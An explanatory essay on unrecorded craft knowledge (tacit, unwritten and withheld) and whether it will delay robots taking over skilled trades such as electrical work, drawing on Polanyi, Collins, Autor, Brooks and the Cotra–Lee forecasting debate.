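# Unrecorded Craft Knowledge and Forecasts of Automating the Skilled Trades

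## What tradespeople know that is not written down

Craft knowledge is the knowledge and skill that a competent tradesperson has and an untrained person with the manual lacks. Electricians, plumbers, welders and machinists all have it, and most learned it by working for years beside someone who already had it. Much of it has never been written down, whether because nobody thought to do so, because tradespeople could not put it into words, or because they preferred not to share knowledge that earns them money.

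Unwritten craft knowledge matters to forecasts of automation because robots that learn from data get their skill from text, recordings of people at work, or practice. Where the recordings do not exist, somebody has to make them, and anyone forecasting when robot electricians will arrive has to estimate how many years that adds. It may add none, because a robot that works in people's houses also needs capable hands, a tolerable price and legal permission to touch the wiring. The last requirement to be met sets the date of automation. For example, if the knowledge is available in 2035 but good enough hands do not arrive until 2040, the time spent collecting the knowledge does not delay automation.

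### A fault in an old house

Unwritten knowledge is craft knowledge that somebody could put into words but nobody has recorded. Suppose an electrician visits an eighty-year-old house where the lights in two upstairs rooms flicker and a breaker sometimes cuts the power to the whole floor. Anyone can look up some of what the electrician knows in the electrical code, such as the size of breaker that may protect a given thickness of wire. But the electrician also knows that the firm that built this street hid its cable joints under the landing floorboards. The electrician would happily tell a stranger about the joints, but none has asked, and no book mentions them.

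An electrician checking a house's wiring tries each terminal with a screwdriver and stops at one that turns slightly too easily. If the owner asks what a good connection feels like, the electrician might say "snug", which is true but doesn't help someone who has never felt one. The electrician is relying on tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words.

The search took twenty minutes, when a competitor would have needed a morning, because the electrician has worked out over the years which point to disconnect first in a house of this type. This is withheld knowledge, because the electrician could pass it on but deliberately keeps it from competitors. The example is invented, and a welder or a plumber would rely on the different kinds of unrecorded knowledge in other proportions.

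The remedy depends on why the knowledge is missing. Unwritten knowledge can, in principle, be codified by asking people what they know and turning their answers into text, drawings, data or software that others can use. Researchers in artificial intelligence tried this on a large scale in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Harry Collins (2024) recalls how they interviewed experts and tried to reproduce in computer code what the experts knew. Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who has studied the passing on of skill since the early 1970s, thinks the resulting programs missed what insiders take for granted, such as when it is legitimate to break a rule. Interviews would find the joints under the landing but would not convey the feel of the screw, which a learner gets by watching and feeling the work, or by practising until it comes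 right. Recording the shortcut requires payment or compulsion, as when an employer makes recording a condition of the job. The wrong remedy wastes effort, since an interviewer who asks about feel gets platitudes, and a film crew that offers no payment may film the slow way of finding the fault.

### Polanyi's claim

Discussions of this subject usually start with a remark by Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, in *The Tacit Dimension*: "We can know more than we can tell." The argument behind it appears in his January 1966 paper, *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, which distinguishes two ways of being aware of something. A person using a stick to feel the way in the dark at first notices jerks against the palm. With practice, the jerks fade from notice and the person feels the tip of the stick touching an object. Polanyi calls the awareness of the jerks subsidiary and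 the awareness of the object focal, and says that we attend *from* the jerks *to* the object. An electrician uses a screwdriver in much the same way, attending to the joint at the far end through pressures in the hand that do not register separately.

This is why asking the electrician to describe the pressures fails. The electrician would have to attend to them, and would then stop learning about the joint from them. Polanyi's example is a pianist who concentrates on the fingers and can no longer play. He also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when questioned. The finding was disputed for years before its main critic accepted it in 1960, and Polanyi was careful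 to treat it as confirmation of a view he already held on other grounds.

Polanyi thinks that even written rules depend on unwritten knowledge. A learner who has memorised a driving manual still has to sit at the wheel and work out which objects and movements the text refers to. He concludes that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable." An apprentice who knows the electrical code by heart faces much the same task as the learner driver when first looking into a loft full of old cable.

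Polanyi's examples concern what people can tell and how they learn, and it is easy to read more into them than that. He gives a formula for balancing on a bicycle, which is to steer into the fall along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed and inversely proportional to the angle of tilt. No cyclist can use this formula, but a machine with quick enough reactions perhaps could. In that case, the cyclist's inability to explain balancing would not be evidence about whether a machine can balance.

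### Collins's three kinds

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds, relational, somatic and collective, according to what stops people from making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge stays tacit for no deep reason. Collins includes trade secrets and tricks, things people don't mention because they wrongly assume the listener knows them, and things they have never noticed are important. His best example is a group of British physicists who tried to copy a new type of laser in the 1970s. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, an essay critical of Collins, quotes his finding that none of them succeeded from written sources alone. One physicist, Bob Harrison, knew that certain wires had to be "short" and made them what he considered short, but the laser did not work. He eventually had to hang heavy components upside down in a steel frame to get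 the wires short enough. Researchers learned only later that the reason was inductance, and anyone could then write down the rule that the wires must be eight inches or less.

Even this shallow kind of tacit knowledge can take years to pass on. For about two decades, physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck, and Western laboratories could not reproduce the measurement. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a group in Glasgow succeeded in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two working visits by one of the Russians. One detail that mattered was the thread that held the crystal, for which the Russians used fine Chinese silk. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing know-how. Western scientists also doubted the Russian results and had little contact with the Russians during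 the Cold War, so the twenty years are a poor guide to how long it would take to collect knowledge from local electricians.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle or type without looking at the keys. People cannot follow instructions for these things fast enough to perform them, but Collins attributes that to the limits of human brains and reactions, and he calls somatic knowledge "generally easy to automate". He concedes in the same chapter that muscle, tendon and brain may have properties that are very hard to reproduce in other materials, and that a machine to play football would be a formidable undertaking. An electrician's feel for a loose terminal probably falls between easy and very hard to automate. A screwdriver that slips at a set torque already replaces part of that feel, but it does not detect that half the strands of the wire have snapped.

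Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Balancing a bicycle takes only somatic knowledge, but riding one through traffic in Delhi or Amsterdam also takes a sense of what other road users expect. Collins argues that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. Electricians make judgements like that all day, such as how much plaster to cut away to reach a cable, or whether to leave old wiring that is ugly but sound. Collins thinks no one can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He chose that qualification deliberately, and in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he disclaims any prophecy and allows that somebody may find a way tomorrow.

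He has since changed his view slightly. In 2024 he accepted that language models undergo something much closer to human socialisation than earlier programs did, but insisted that they lack the early upbringing on which the rest of socialisation depends. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) add that the models build on written text, whereas experts, such as gravitational-wave physicists, form much of their tacit judgement by talking within closed groups. Electricians' talk on site presumably goes unrecorded too.

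Collins uses "tacit" more broadly than the electrician example does. His relational kind includes both the joints under the landing (unwritten) and the testing shortcut (withheld), while his somatic and collective kinds together make up what the example calls tacit. The code is his explicit knowledge. The match is imperfect because Collins also counts as relational some knowledge that would take absurdly long to describe, so people convey it by pointing. Showing works better than asking for this knowledge. He also stresses that the kinds usually occur together, and he objected when a reviewer offered the skill of a master craftsman as an example of the relational kind alone. The labels therefore apply to pieces of knowledge, and a forecaster cannot classify a whole trade under one of them.

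*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises a deeper objection, that Collins confuses knowledge with the task it is used for. On his account, a cyclist's knowledge becomes less tacit once someone builds a robot that can balance, although nothing about the cyclist has changed. The objection seems fair as philosophy, but forecasters are interested in the task, so it is useful to ask, as Collins does, whether a machine could do it by other means. In his example, an experienced warehouseman can walk to any part in a factory store but could never list where everything is. The firm doesn't need to extract this knowledge, because numbered racks and a catalogue serve the same purpose. Task redesign means changing the product, tools or workplace so that a machine can do the task without the craftsman's skill.

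### How a robot acquires a skill

A robot that learns from people starts with demonstrations, which are recordings of somebody doing the task. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot by remote control, tightening a screw with the robot's own gripper, while a computer records the camera images and the movement of every joint. First-person video, filmed by a camera the worker wears, is easier to collect because the electrician can work as usual, but it shows human hands instead of robot joints and does not record the pressure on the palm. In imitation learning, a neural network, which is a program with many adjustable numbers, receives one moment of a recording and predicts the next movement. The training software adjusts the numbers to bring the prediction closer to what the person did, and repeats this across all the recordings. Nobody has to state a rule, so *Polanyi's Paradox and the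 Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014), which brought Polanyi into the debate about automation and jobs, describes learning from human examples as computer science's attempt to overcome the paradox. The method's weakness is that a robot has no example to copy when it drifts into a position unlike any in the recordings.

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, can work without a teacher. Each attempt the robot makes is scored, and the training software makes the movements that led to good scores more likely next time. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and, as Collins notes, become unbeatable in a day or two. But chess has complete rules, and losing a game does no harm. With wiring, engineers must first decide what to score, perhaps low resistance across the joint and a wire that holds under a hard tug, and a bad attempt can ruin the terminal or start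 a fire. They therefore run much of the practice in computer simulation and hope that the skill carries over to real wire. Where the method works, the robot may find a trick that tradespeople have been withholding, without anyone having to be paid for it.

Developers often combine the two methods, starting from a robot foundation model, which is a large model trained on many tasks and robots and then adapted to a particular job. They want the model to transfer, meaning to succeed with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. An electrician's robot would need a great deal of transfer, because the training data will not include this landing.

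### What "automating a trade" can mean

In its weakest sense, "automating a trade" means that a machine can do one task, such as tightening the terminals in a new panel on a workbench. The only craft knowledge this task requires may be knowing by feel when a screw is tight enough, and a torque setting may replace that.

The claim that a machine can do the whole job, from the family's phone call to steady lights, is much bigger than the claim that it can do each task on a list. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, the MIT economist Michael Piore doubts that the second claim establishes the first. Piore watched factories install new equipment. The engineers who had designed a machine ran it at first, then handed it over to workers with less schooling. Those workers came to understand it in a different way, had great trouble explaining what they were doing, and often altered the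 machine or the way they worked with their colleagues. Their knowledge was partly about how one operation affected the next. An electrician's is too, since an owner's passing remark about a damp wall can change the order of the tests. Piore also relays an opposing argument from Marx. No one could have imagined a single machine doing a master pin maker's work, but once employers had split the work into drawing wire, cutting it and so on, each step could have its own machine.

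The third sense is that machines have replaced most of the people in the trade. Even once a robot can do the job, this won't happen until robots are cheaper than electricians and there are enough of them, and until insurers, licensing boards and householders accept them. Price or licensing may therefore delay replacement for years after robots have acquired the craft knowledge. Employment could also fall steeply before any robot can do the whole job, if machines and factory-made wiring take over so many tasks that a few electricians can do the rest. A published forecast that gives a year for the automation of electricians is hard to use unless the reader knows which of these events the year refers to.

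## The case that missing craft knowledge will slow machines

In a 2014 paper on Polanyi's paradox, the MIT economist David Autor made the best-known argument that tacit knowledge protects jobs from machines. He has since given up one of its premises. Others have reached a similar conclusion by arguing from the sense of touch and from factory know-how.

### Autor's argument of 2014

Autor does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

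1. A computer carries out a task by following steps that a programmer has written out in advance.
2. A programmer can write out the steps only if somebody knows them explicitly.
3. People do many tasks without knowing explicitly how they do them, especially tasks that call for flexibility, judgement and common sense.
4. Programmers therefore cannot automate those tasks by writing out the steps, and people will go on doing them unless engineers find some other way.

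Autor's example is the car windshield. Robots fit windshields to new cars on the assembly line, but a human technician replaces a broken one. The technician has to remove the broken glass, prepare the frame and fit the new glass to that particular car. Autor thought no robot of the time could adapt to such work at a reasonable cost.

Fitting windshields in a factory differs from replacing them in repairs much as wiring a new panel on a workbench differs from replacing one in an old house. But the windshield jobs differ in more than the tacit knowledge they require. A factory robot fits windshields all day in one spot, whereas a repair robot would have to travel to each car and would do far fewer in a day. Repairs might stay with people for that reason even if all of the technician's knowledge could be programmed into the robot.

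Autor himself named two ways around the problem. Engineers can redesign the task by simplifying the machine's surroundings, as they do on an assembly line. They can also use machine learning, though Autor was unsure how far that would go. Some researchers expected it to match people once there was enough data and computing power, while others suspected it would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. That weakness would matter for electrical work in old houses, where exceptions come up most days.

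Piore reads Autor's 2014 paper as saying that machines could never fully replace the human capacity to generate tacit knowledge, a stronger claim than Autor made. He calls Autor's conclusions premature, though not necessarily wrong, but his objection could strengthen the case that automation will be delayed. He thinks economists are wrong to treat knowledge as a stock, because workers keep producing more of it. At the Horndal iron works in Sweden, productivity rose by about 2% a year for fifteen years without any new investment. Piore also describes Mexican immigrants on building sites in Philadelphia, who adapted techniques from home to local tools and materials and watched American workers from a distance. If Piore is right, a company that filmed every electrician in the country in 2027 would have an outdated archive a few years later.

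### What Autor now thinks

By 2024 Autor had dropped the premise that a computer needs its steps written out. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) calls AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" because it learns by example. But he still thought that robots able to do physically demanding jobs affordably in unpredictable places were a distant prospect. His evidence was the driverless car, which the leading technology companies had failed to deliver despite enormous spending. A machine can easily turn a steering wheel, but it struggles to interpret pedestrians, road hazards and bad weather. Autor thought installing a breaker box required far more than driving did.

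That comparison is now dated. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 magazine debate, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says the driverless-taxi company Waymo now basically has working technology. He expects Waymo to need years more to build the cars and win regulators' approval, but those obstacles differ from the one Autor described.

Autor also imagines replacing the fuse box in his nineteenth-century house by following a YouTube video, without ever having held a pair of electrical pliers. He would eventually notice that his fuse box was not quite like the one in the video, and by then he would be risking a shock or a fire. He tells the story to show that instructions are most useful to people who already have some expertise. It also shows how little a single recording contains. An electrician has seen hundreds of fuse boxes, but a robot trained on one video would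 get stuck about where Autor would.

Autor has since gone further, writing with Thompson in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that AI "has arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox". Before AI, they say, almost the only tools that could learn from experience were work animals. In their example, a medical program built to tell diseases apart by ten variables could never discover that an eleventh mattered, but a modern learning system could. Autor calls the result Polanyi's revenge because, he says, computers now know more than they can tell us. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

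They say that these systems find hidden rules in text, computer code, images and sound, but they don't mention touch. In his March 2026 lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor still asks which tasks are bottlenecks to automation, and tasks that rely on touch are plausible candidates.

### Brooks and the sense of touch

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, based this argument on touch in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025). Companies that make humanoid robots want them to step into existing jobs without any change to the workplace. Two of these companies, Figure and Tesla, had decided to train their robots on video of people at work. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks carrying five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up.

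Brooks thinks these companies are copying three earlier successes of machine learning (speech recognition, image labelling and language models) but have missed that all three relied on signals people already knew how to record. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice must survive compression for a listener to understand it. Cameras store a scene for someone who was not there, and writing does the same for language. If a person can understand the recording, it must contain enough information. People cannot yet capture, store, send or replay touch.

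As evidence that touch matters, Brooks points to two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and sensors in the muscles and tendons register force. He concludes that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data."

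The films are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show only one person, and she did light the match. A robot that took 28 seconds over a job might still be worth having if it were cheap. But the woman had learned to strike matches with working fingertips and could still feel with the rest of her hand, so a robot with no sense of touch would be at a greater disadvantage. The films show that touch helps a great deal, but not whether a machine could manage without it.

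Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most systems learn to link current sensor readings to an immediate movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity. He bases that figure on his general rule about robots and on the fact that no laboratory had come close to demonstrating real dexterity, not on an estimate of how long it would take to collect touch data. He discloses a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to persuade investors who prefer humanoids.

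Brooks's argument had not changed when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported it in *Fortune* the following February. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, mentions a reply she has seen others make. A driverless car's cameras are worse than human eyes, but the car also has radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A robot hand might likewise combine a pressure sensor with infrared and other sensors that people lack. This seems a good answer for the electrician's loose terminal, because a meter can measure the joint's resistance and a thermal camera can show that it is running hot. But recordings of people at work would not contain the new sensors' readings either, so the robot would have to learn through practice what those readings mean.

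Brooks approves of a compromise from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. The group fixed a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The robot hand copies the wearer's movements while its touch sensors record the contact. Other laboratories are also testing how much touch sensing adds.

### A chip factory without its staff

Lee's opponent in the debate is Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. They disagree about when AI will reach a milestone well beyond automating electricians' work. Cotra (2026) defined it in January, in *Self-sufficient AI*, as a population of AI systems that could keep making copies of itself if all humans suddenly died. It would need its own mines, power stations and chip factories, and robots to run them. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not by early 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10%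 chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Part of Lee's case is a thought experiment in which everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity would quite possibly take decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that keep a certain machine from developing a certain problem.

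Settings are unwritten knowledge rather than tacit knowledge, since the engineer who knows them could type them into a spreadsheet. Restarting is slow in Lee's story partly because nobody asked the engineers before they vanished. In a real transition, they would still be at work while companies automated the factory. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence that textbooks leave a lot out than that machines would need decades to learn what is missing.

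Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on the missing knowledge by reinforcement learning, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. Alternatively, Cotra says, AI systems may become so good at learning in general that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questions how profitable automation would be, since replacing workers saves only their wages if they are not what limits a factory's output. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is outpacing what TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but wonders whether the difficulty of moving tacit knowledge from Taiwan to America is what delays them. He adds that he does not know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

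Cotra's replies are less convincing for an old house than for a chip factory. Training a robot on the skills that all electricians share might pay very well, but nobody would spend much to learn the habits of the firm that wired one street. And few householders would let a robot do the job badly at first.

The gap of about forty years between the two forecasts reflects more than the delay caused by missing knowledge. Lee brings up tacit knowledge late in the conversation, after robots' clumsy hands, energy use, reliability and repair costs. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to the hundred million or more affordable robots that could replace people. He also recalls visiting a company six years earlier whose delivery robots already worked well on the pavements of a university campus. They are still not everywhere, although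 he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough.

Lee expects that, a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, AI could in theory run a society by giving instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces. AI would by then have the knowledge but still need people to do the physical work, so his dates are mostly evidence for a delay caused by hardware. Cotra thinks that robots' brains are holding them back more than their bodies are, which leaves more room for missing knowledge to matter, yet she gives the earlier date.

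### From "cannot be told" to "cannot be learned"

Autor's 2014 premises show only that programmers cannot write the electrician's feel for a screw into a conventional program. A machine might still acquire it, since some machines, like people, can learn from examples what nobody can tell them. Nobody can say exactly how they recognise a face, but software trained on labelled photographs recognises faces.

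Autor and Thompson accept this, and so do some people who still hold the older view. British Progress' *Is AI the new breadwinner?* gives the example of a cardiologist who can tell one kind of heart murmur from another in seconds. The essay grants that statistical systems can sometimes infer from data what is hard to state as explicit rules. It argues instead that such judgement is hard to capture reliably in training data and hard to apply across different real settings.

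A machine can learn a skill from examples only if there are enough of them, covering rare cases as well as common ones, and they contain the information the skill depends on. Photographs of faces meet both requirements because there are billions of them, and each contains what a person uses to recognise the face. The argument that tacit knowledge will delay automation of the skilled trades holds only if recordings of trade work fail at least one of these requirements.

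There may well be too little training data, a problem that the roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the "data gap". Rare cases are the hardest, because even a large collection contains few examples of each. Lee says that Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. An electrician's robot that wired 99% of terminals correctly would leave a bad connection in most houses.

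The missing signal is a separate problem that more video does not solve. When an electrician in a first-person video stops to tighten a screw, the video shows that something was wrong with the screw, but not the pressure the electrician felt. A learning system could train on ten thousand hours of such video and still not learn how to find the next loose screw. A torque sensor in the screwdriver's handle might solve this problem cheaply.

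The remaining claim is more modest than the one Autor made in 2014, but more useful for forecasting. Forecasters can estimate the cost of supplying the missing recordings and sensors, and can at least guess how long it would take.

### What the view predicts

Some of the view's predictions can't be used to test it because they also follow from rival views. Nearly everyone expects robots to work in factories before they do repairs, and in new houses before old ones. Varied surroundings call for more knowledge, but they also call for better hardware and raise the cost of each job, so the windshield pattern is consistent with every account. Testing whether missing knowledge is the binding constraint, meaning the last requirement to be met, requires cases where a robot or a person has everything except the knowledge.

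Teleoperation provides such a case. Suppose an experienced electrician wires a socket by steering a robot remotely, and the same robot fails when it works alone. Its hands were good enough, so it must have lacked something the electrician knew. People who think the main shortage is data should expect this result often, while people who blame the hardware should expect the electrician to fail as well. Brooks should also expect the electrician to fail, because the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. In 2025 he quoted an estimate by his colleague Benjie Holson that robots trained on remote-controlled demonstrations were accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels but not for putting a screwdriver into a terminal.

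One could also send an untrained person into the house with a camera and an earpiece, and have an AI system give the instructions. The person has excellent hands and a full sense of touch, so if AI systems haven't learned important craft knowledge, the person should get stuck, as Autor expected to with his fuse box. If the job goes well, the machines already have most of the knowledge they need, and the delay must have another cause.

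The view also implies that robots will improve at a trade once enough of its work has been recorded. If a company recorded a hundred thousand hours of work on electrical panels, capturing forces as well as images, existing robots should soon get better at panels but remain poor at trades that nobody had recorded. If hardware were the obstacle, the recordings would change little until robots had better hands. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on many physical tasks at around the same time, as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing. On her account, trades with few recordings should not lag far behind the others.

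If Piore's version is right, the delay should also recur each time manufacturers bring out a new kind of equipment, with electricians working out its quirks first and robots falling behind for a while. The lag would be short if robots could learn on the job, but in January 2026 Cotra listed learning on the job among the things AI agents still did worse than people.

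## The case that machines can get the knowledge or do without it

People who expect missing craft knowledge to cause little delay mostly accept that it is missing, but they think there are ways around it. Robot companies can record people at work, robots can practise until they find their own techniques, and manufacturers can redesign pipes and wiring so that joining them takes no skill. An AI system could also supply the expertise while an untrained person does the manual work.

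### Recording people at work

Generalist, a company that trains robot foundation models, also invokes Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge in its essay *Physical Commonsense*. It asks readers to watch their hands as they take a book from a tightly packed shelf. People may nudge the book sideways to make room for their fingers or slide it to the edge before lifting it, usually without noticing. Generalist argues that no model can learn this from internet text, because text does not record what a hand felt or what happened when it moved.

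Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains why nobody has filled the gap. People don't post instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could explain it anyway. The roboticist Hans Moravec had observed that things people find easy, such as picking up a chess piece, are harder for machines than things people find hard, such as playing chess. Physical Intelligence, which also trains robot foundation models, attributes this to a shortage of data. Machines have learned many skills that engineers struggled to program, but only where there were examples to learn from.

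The plan is to train one large model on recordings of people doing a great many different things. Engineers then adapt the model to a particular job with a much smaller set of recordings. Physical Intelligence says it is trying to teach the model a broad enough base of behaviours, not everything a robot might do. If that works, nobody has to film electricians for years, because the model will have learned to grip, twist and push from recordings made in kitchens and warehouses, and may need only a few hours of wiring footage. Physical Intelligence also expects that once the basic movements are reliable, people will be able to improve a robot's work by coaching it in words, as an electrician might by telling it about the joints under the landing.

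Generalist hopes to train robots with almost no recordings of the particular job. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot that attempts a new task after a person demonstrates it once, in 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. The company says it is far easier to show someone how to fit two Lego bricks together than to describe it. It admits that the tasks so far are simple and short.

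The companies disagree about what to record. Figure's *Project Go-Big* argues that humanoid robots can learn directly from first-person video because their viewpoint and joints are similar to people's. The company arranged to film in buildings owned by Brookfield, a property investor. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app, launched later, that pays people to film themselves doing tasks at home or at work, from folding laundry to changing oil. Figure values the variety, since each person brings unfamiliar objects and their own way of doing the task.

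Generalist pays more attention to how the work feels to the person doing it. It thinks teleoperation often produces poor training data, because the operator sees the scene after a delay, feels little, and has to plan where to put each finger. The resulting movements are stiff, and speeding up the recording doesn't help, because real objects would still fall at their normal speed. Generalist's contributors instead hold lightweight grippers that let them feel the force of contact. People have used these grippers to knit, peel potatoes and paint miniatures. According to Generalist's *GEN-1*, the company trains its base model entirely on recordings from devices that people wear or hold, without any robot data.

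This partly answers Brooks, who complained that companies were collecting only visual data. A person who can feel a screw will tighten it naturally, but the robot's training data will include that feel only if the device also records the forces, which Figure's videos do not. Figure's processing could make matters worse for electrical work, because its software keeps the collection varied by discarding video that closely resembles what the company already has. A sound terminal and a loose one look almost identical, so the software might discard the example most needed to train the robot.

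Recording mainly captures tacit knowledge, because it shows what people do without asking them to explain it. It also captures some unwritten knowledge. A film might show an electrician lifting the landing floorboards before looking anywhere else, though it would not show why. Recording cannot capture withheld knowledge if the electrician works the slow way whenever the camera is on.

The plan is weakest on transfer to unfamiliar places. Benjie Holson devised the household challenges that Physical Intelligence calls the Robot Olympics. In an interview for Béchard's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he praises the company's results but warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. He says each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Suppose a robot can learn to wire one model of panel on a bench from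 ten hours of recordings. If adding other panels, occupied houses and very old houses each multiplies the data needed by ten, the robot would need 10,000 hours, not counting recordings of the faults an electrician sees once a year.

It is unclear whether anyone can predict the requirement in advance. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* that robot learning has not yet shown a reliable scaling law, meaning a regular relation between a model's performance and the data and computing power used to train it. They blame the cost of physical data and the limits of simulation. The company Generalist says it has found such laws. Its *Beyond World Models* (2026) also dismisses the idea that robot data is scarce as "not a long-term view", since companies can keep collecting more. That seems right about the supply, but a law that holds for a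 company's own test tasks may not hold for work in a loft full of old cable.

### Letting robots practise

Robots may not need people to teach them. The best-known argument for this is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that AI researchers have made the same mistake repeatedly over seventy years. They build what they know about a subject into their programs, which helps for a while. But as computing gets cheaper, more general methods that use far more of it outperform these programs. By general methods he means search, which is trying out many possibilities, and learning.

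Chess researchers had tried for years to give programs a human understanding of the game. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search instead, and some of the researchers objected that this was brute force and not how people played. Twenty years later, Go programs also succeeded through search, combined with what they learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical systems beat systems based on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In "The Bitter Lesson," Richard Sutton concludes that researchers should want machines that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered."

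On that view, collecting what electricians know repeats the old mistake. The essay counts less clearly against recording electricians at work. In 2019 Sutton mostly criticized ideas that researchers had built in by hand, and he credited modern speech recognition partly to learning from huge sets of examples, which come from people. He was clearer later, in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where he calls language models both a good and a bad example of his lesson. They made excellent use of computing power, but they depend on human writing, which is limited. The supply of recordings of tradespeople is presumably limited too, and would run out sooner.

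Besides practising in simulators that engineers write, a robot can learn a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action it might take. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Step Toward World Models* that the robot can then test its plans internally and make fewer costly or dangerous attempts in reality. Robots can also practise on the real task once they have learned the basics from people. Physical Intelligence published a method of this kind in November 2025. The company's Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, the guests on Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, use it to improve on what imitation alone can achieve.

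Practice could replace a good deal of tacit knowledge, because the robot develops its own feel for the work. It could also replace some withheld knowledge, because the robot may find the electrician's shortcut by chance. Robots would also have an advantage over apprentices, because, as Sutton points out, people will be able to copy a robot along with everything it has learned and let the copies go on learning. If one robot worked out the quirks of a new breaker, every robot of that make could have the knowledge the next day. That would shorten the lag that, if Piore is right, recurs with each new kind of equipment.

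Engineers still have to decide what to score, however, which is much harder for the amount of plaster to cut away than for the resistance of a joint. Generalist concedes that success depends on the task and the user, and that it includes what the robot should not do. Engineers therefore still need the judgements that Collins calls collective tacit knowledge to decide what to score.

Simulation has a worse problem. Sutton himself is among those who argue that a simulator written by people will always leave things out, such as the friction and wear in the robot's own motors. He and Khurram Javed, a former student with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, hold what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any mind or program within it. The podcast's host, Sonya Huang, objected that newer driverless-car companies had trained mostly in simulation and done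 well. Javed asked in reply how many engineers that took, and said he was sure they had to build the simulator, find where it differed from the road and correct it, several times.

For old houses, training in a simulator brings back the problem of missing knowledge. A programmer who doesn't know that eighty-year-old rubber insulation can crumble when bent will leave that out of the simulator, and the robot will learn to bend old cables as freely as new ones. Javed wants robots to learn their own simulators from experience and keep correcting them, but they would then need experience with old wiring. A company could buy panels and cable from demolished buildings and let robots practice on them with the power off, even if the robots damage them. That should teach the robots about crumbling insulation, but not how to trace a fault through an occupied house.

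### Changing the work instead

A machine doesn't need a skill that the work no longer requires. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that production requires dexterity today only because people designed it around workers with hands. AI systems write software without typing on keyboards. Likewise, a robot doesn't need to hold a drill in its fingers if an engineer can mount the drill on its arm.

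The building trades have been adopting methods that require less craft knowledge, for reasons unrelated to robots. To solder a copper pipe, a plumber cleans it, coats it with flux, heats the joint and feeds in solder at the right moment, which takes practice to judge. A push-fit joint contains a rubber seal and a ring of metal teeth, and the plumber just pushes the pipe in as far as it will go. With plug-in wiring, a factory attaches the connectors and the installer clicks them together. Factory workers can also put pipes and cables into a prefabricated wall while it lies on a table, so the crew on site only has to fix the wall in place and connect it to its neighbours.

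The designer of a push-fit plumbing joint has replaced soldering, which needs judgement, with a part that either fits or doesn't. The installer still needs to know that the joint can leak if the end of the pipe is scratched or isn't pushed all the way in, but that can be printed on the packet, and a machine could check for it with a camera. A machine fitting these joints doesn't need plumbers' tacit knowledge of soldering, so it doesn't matter whether they would have shared it.

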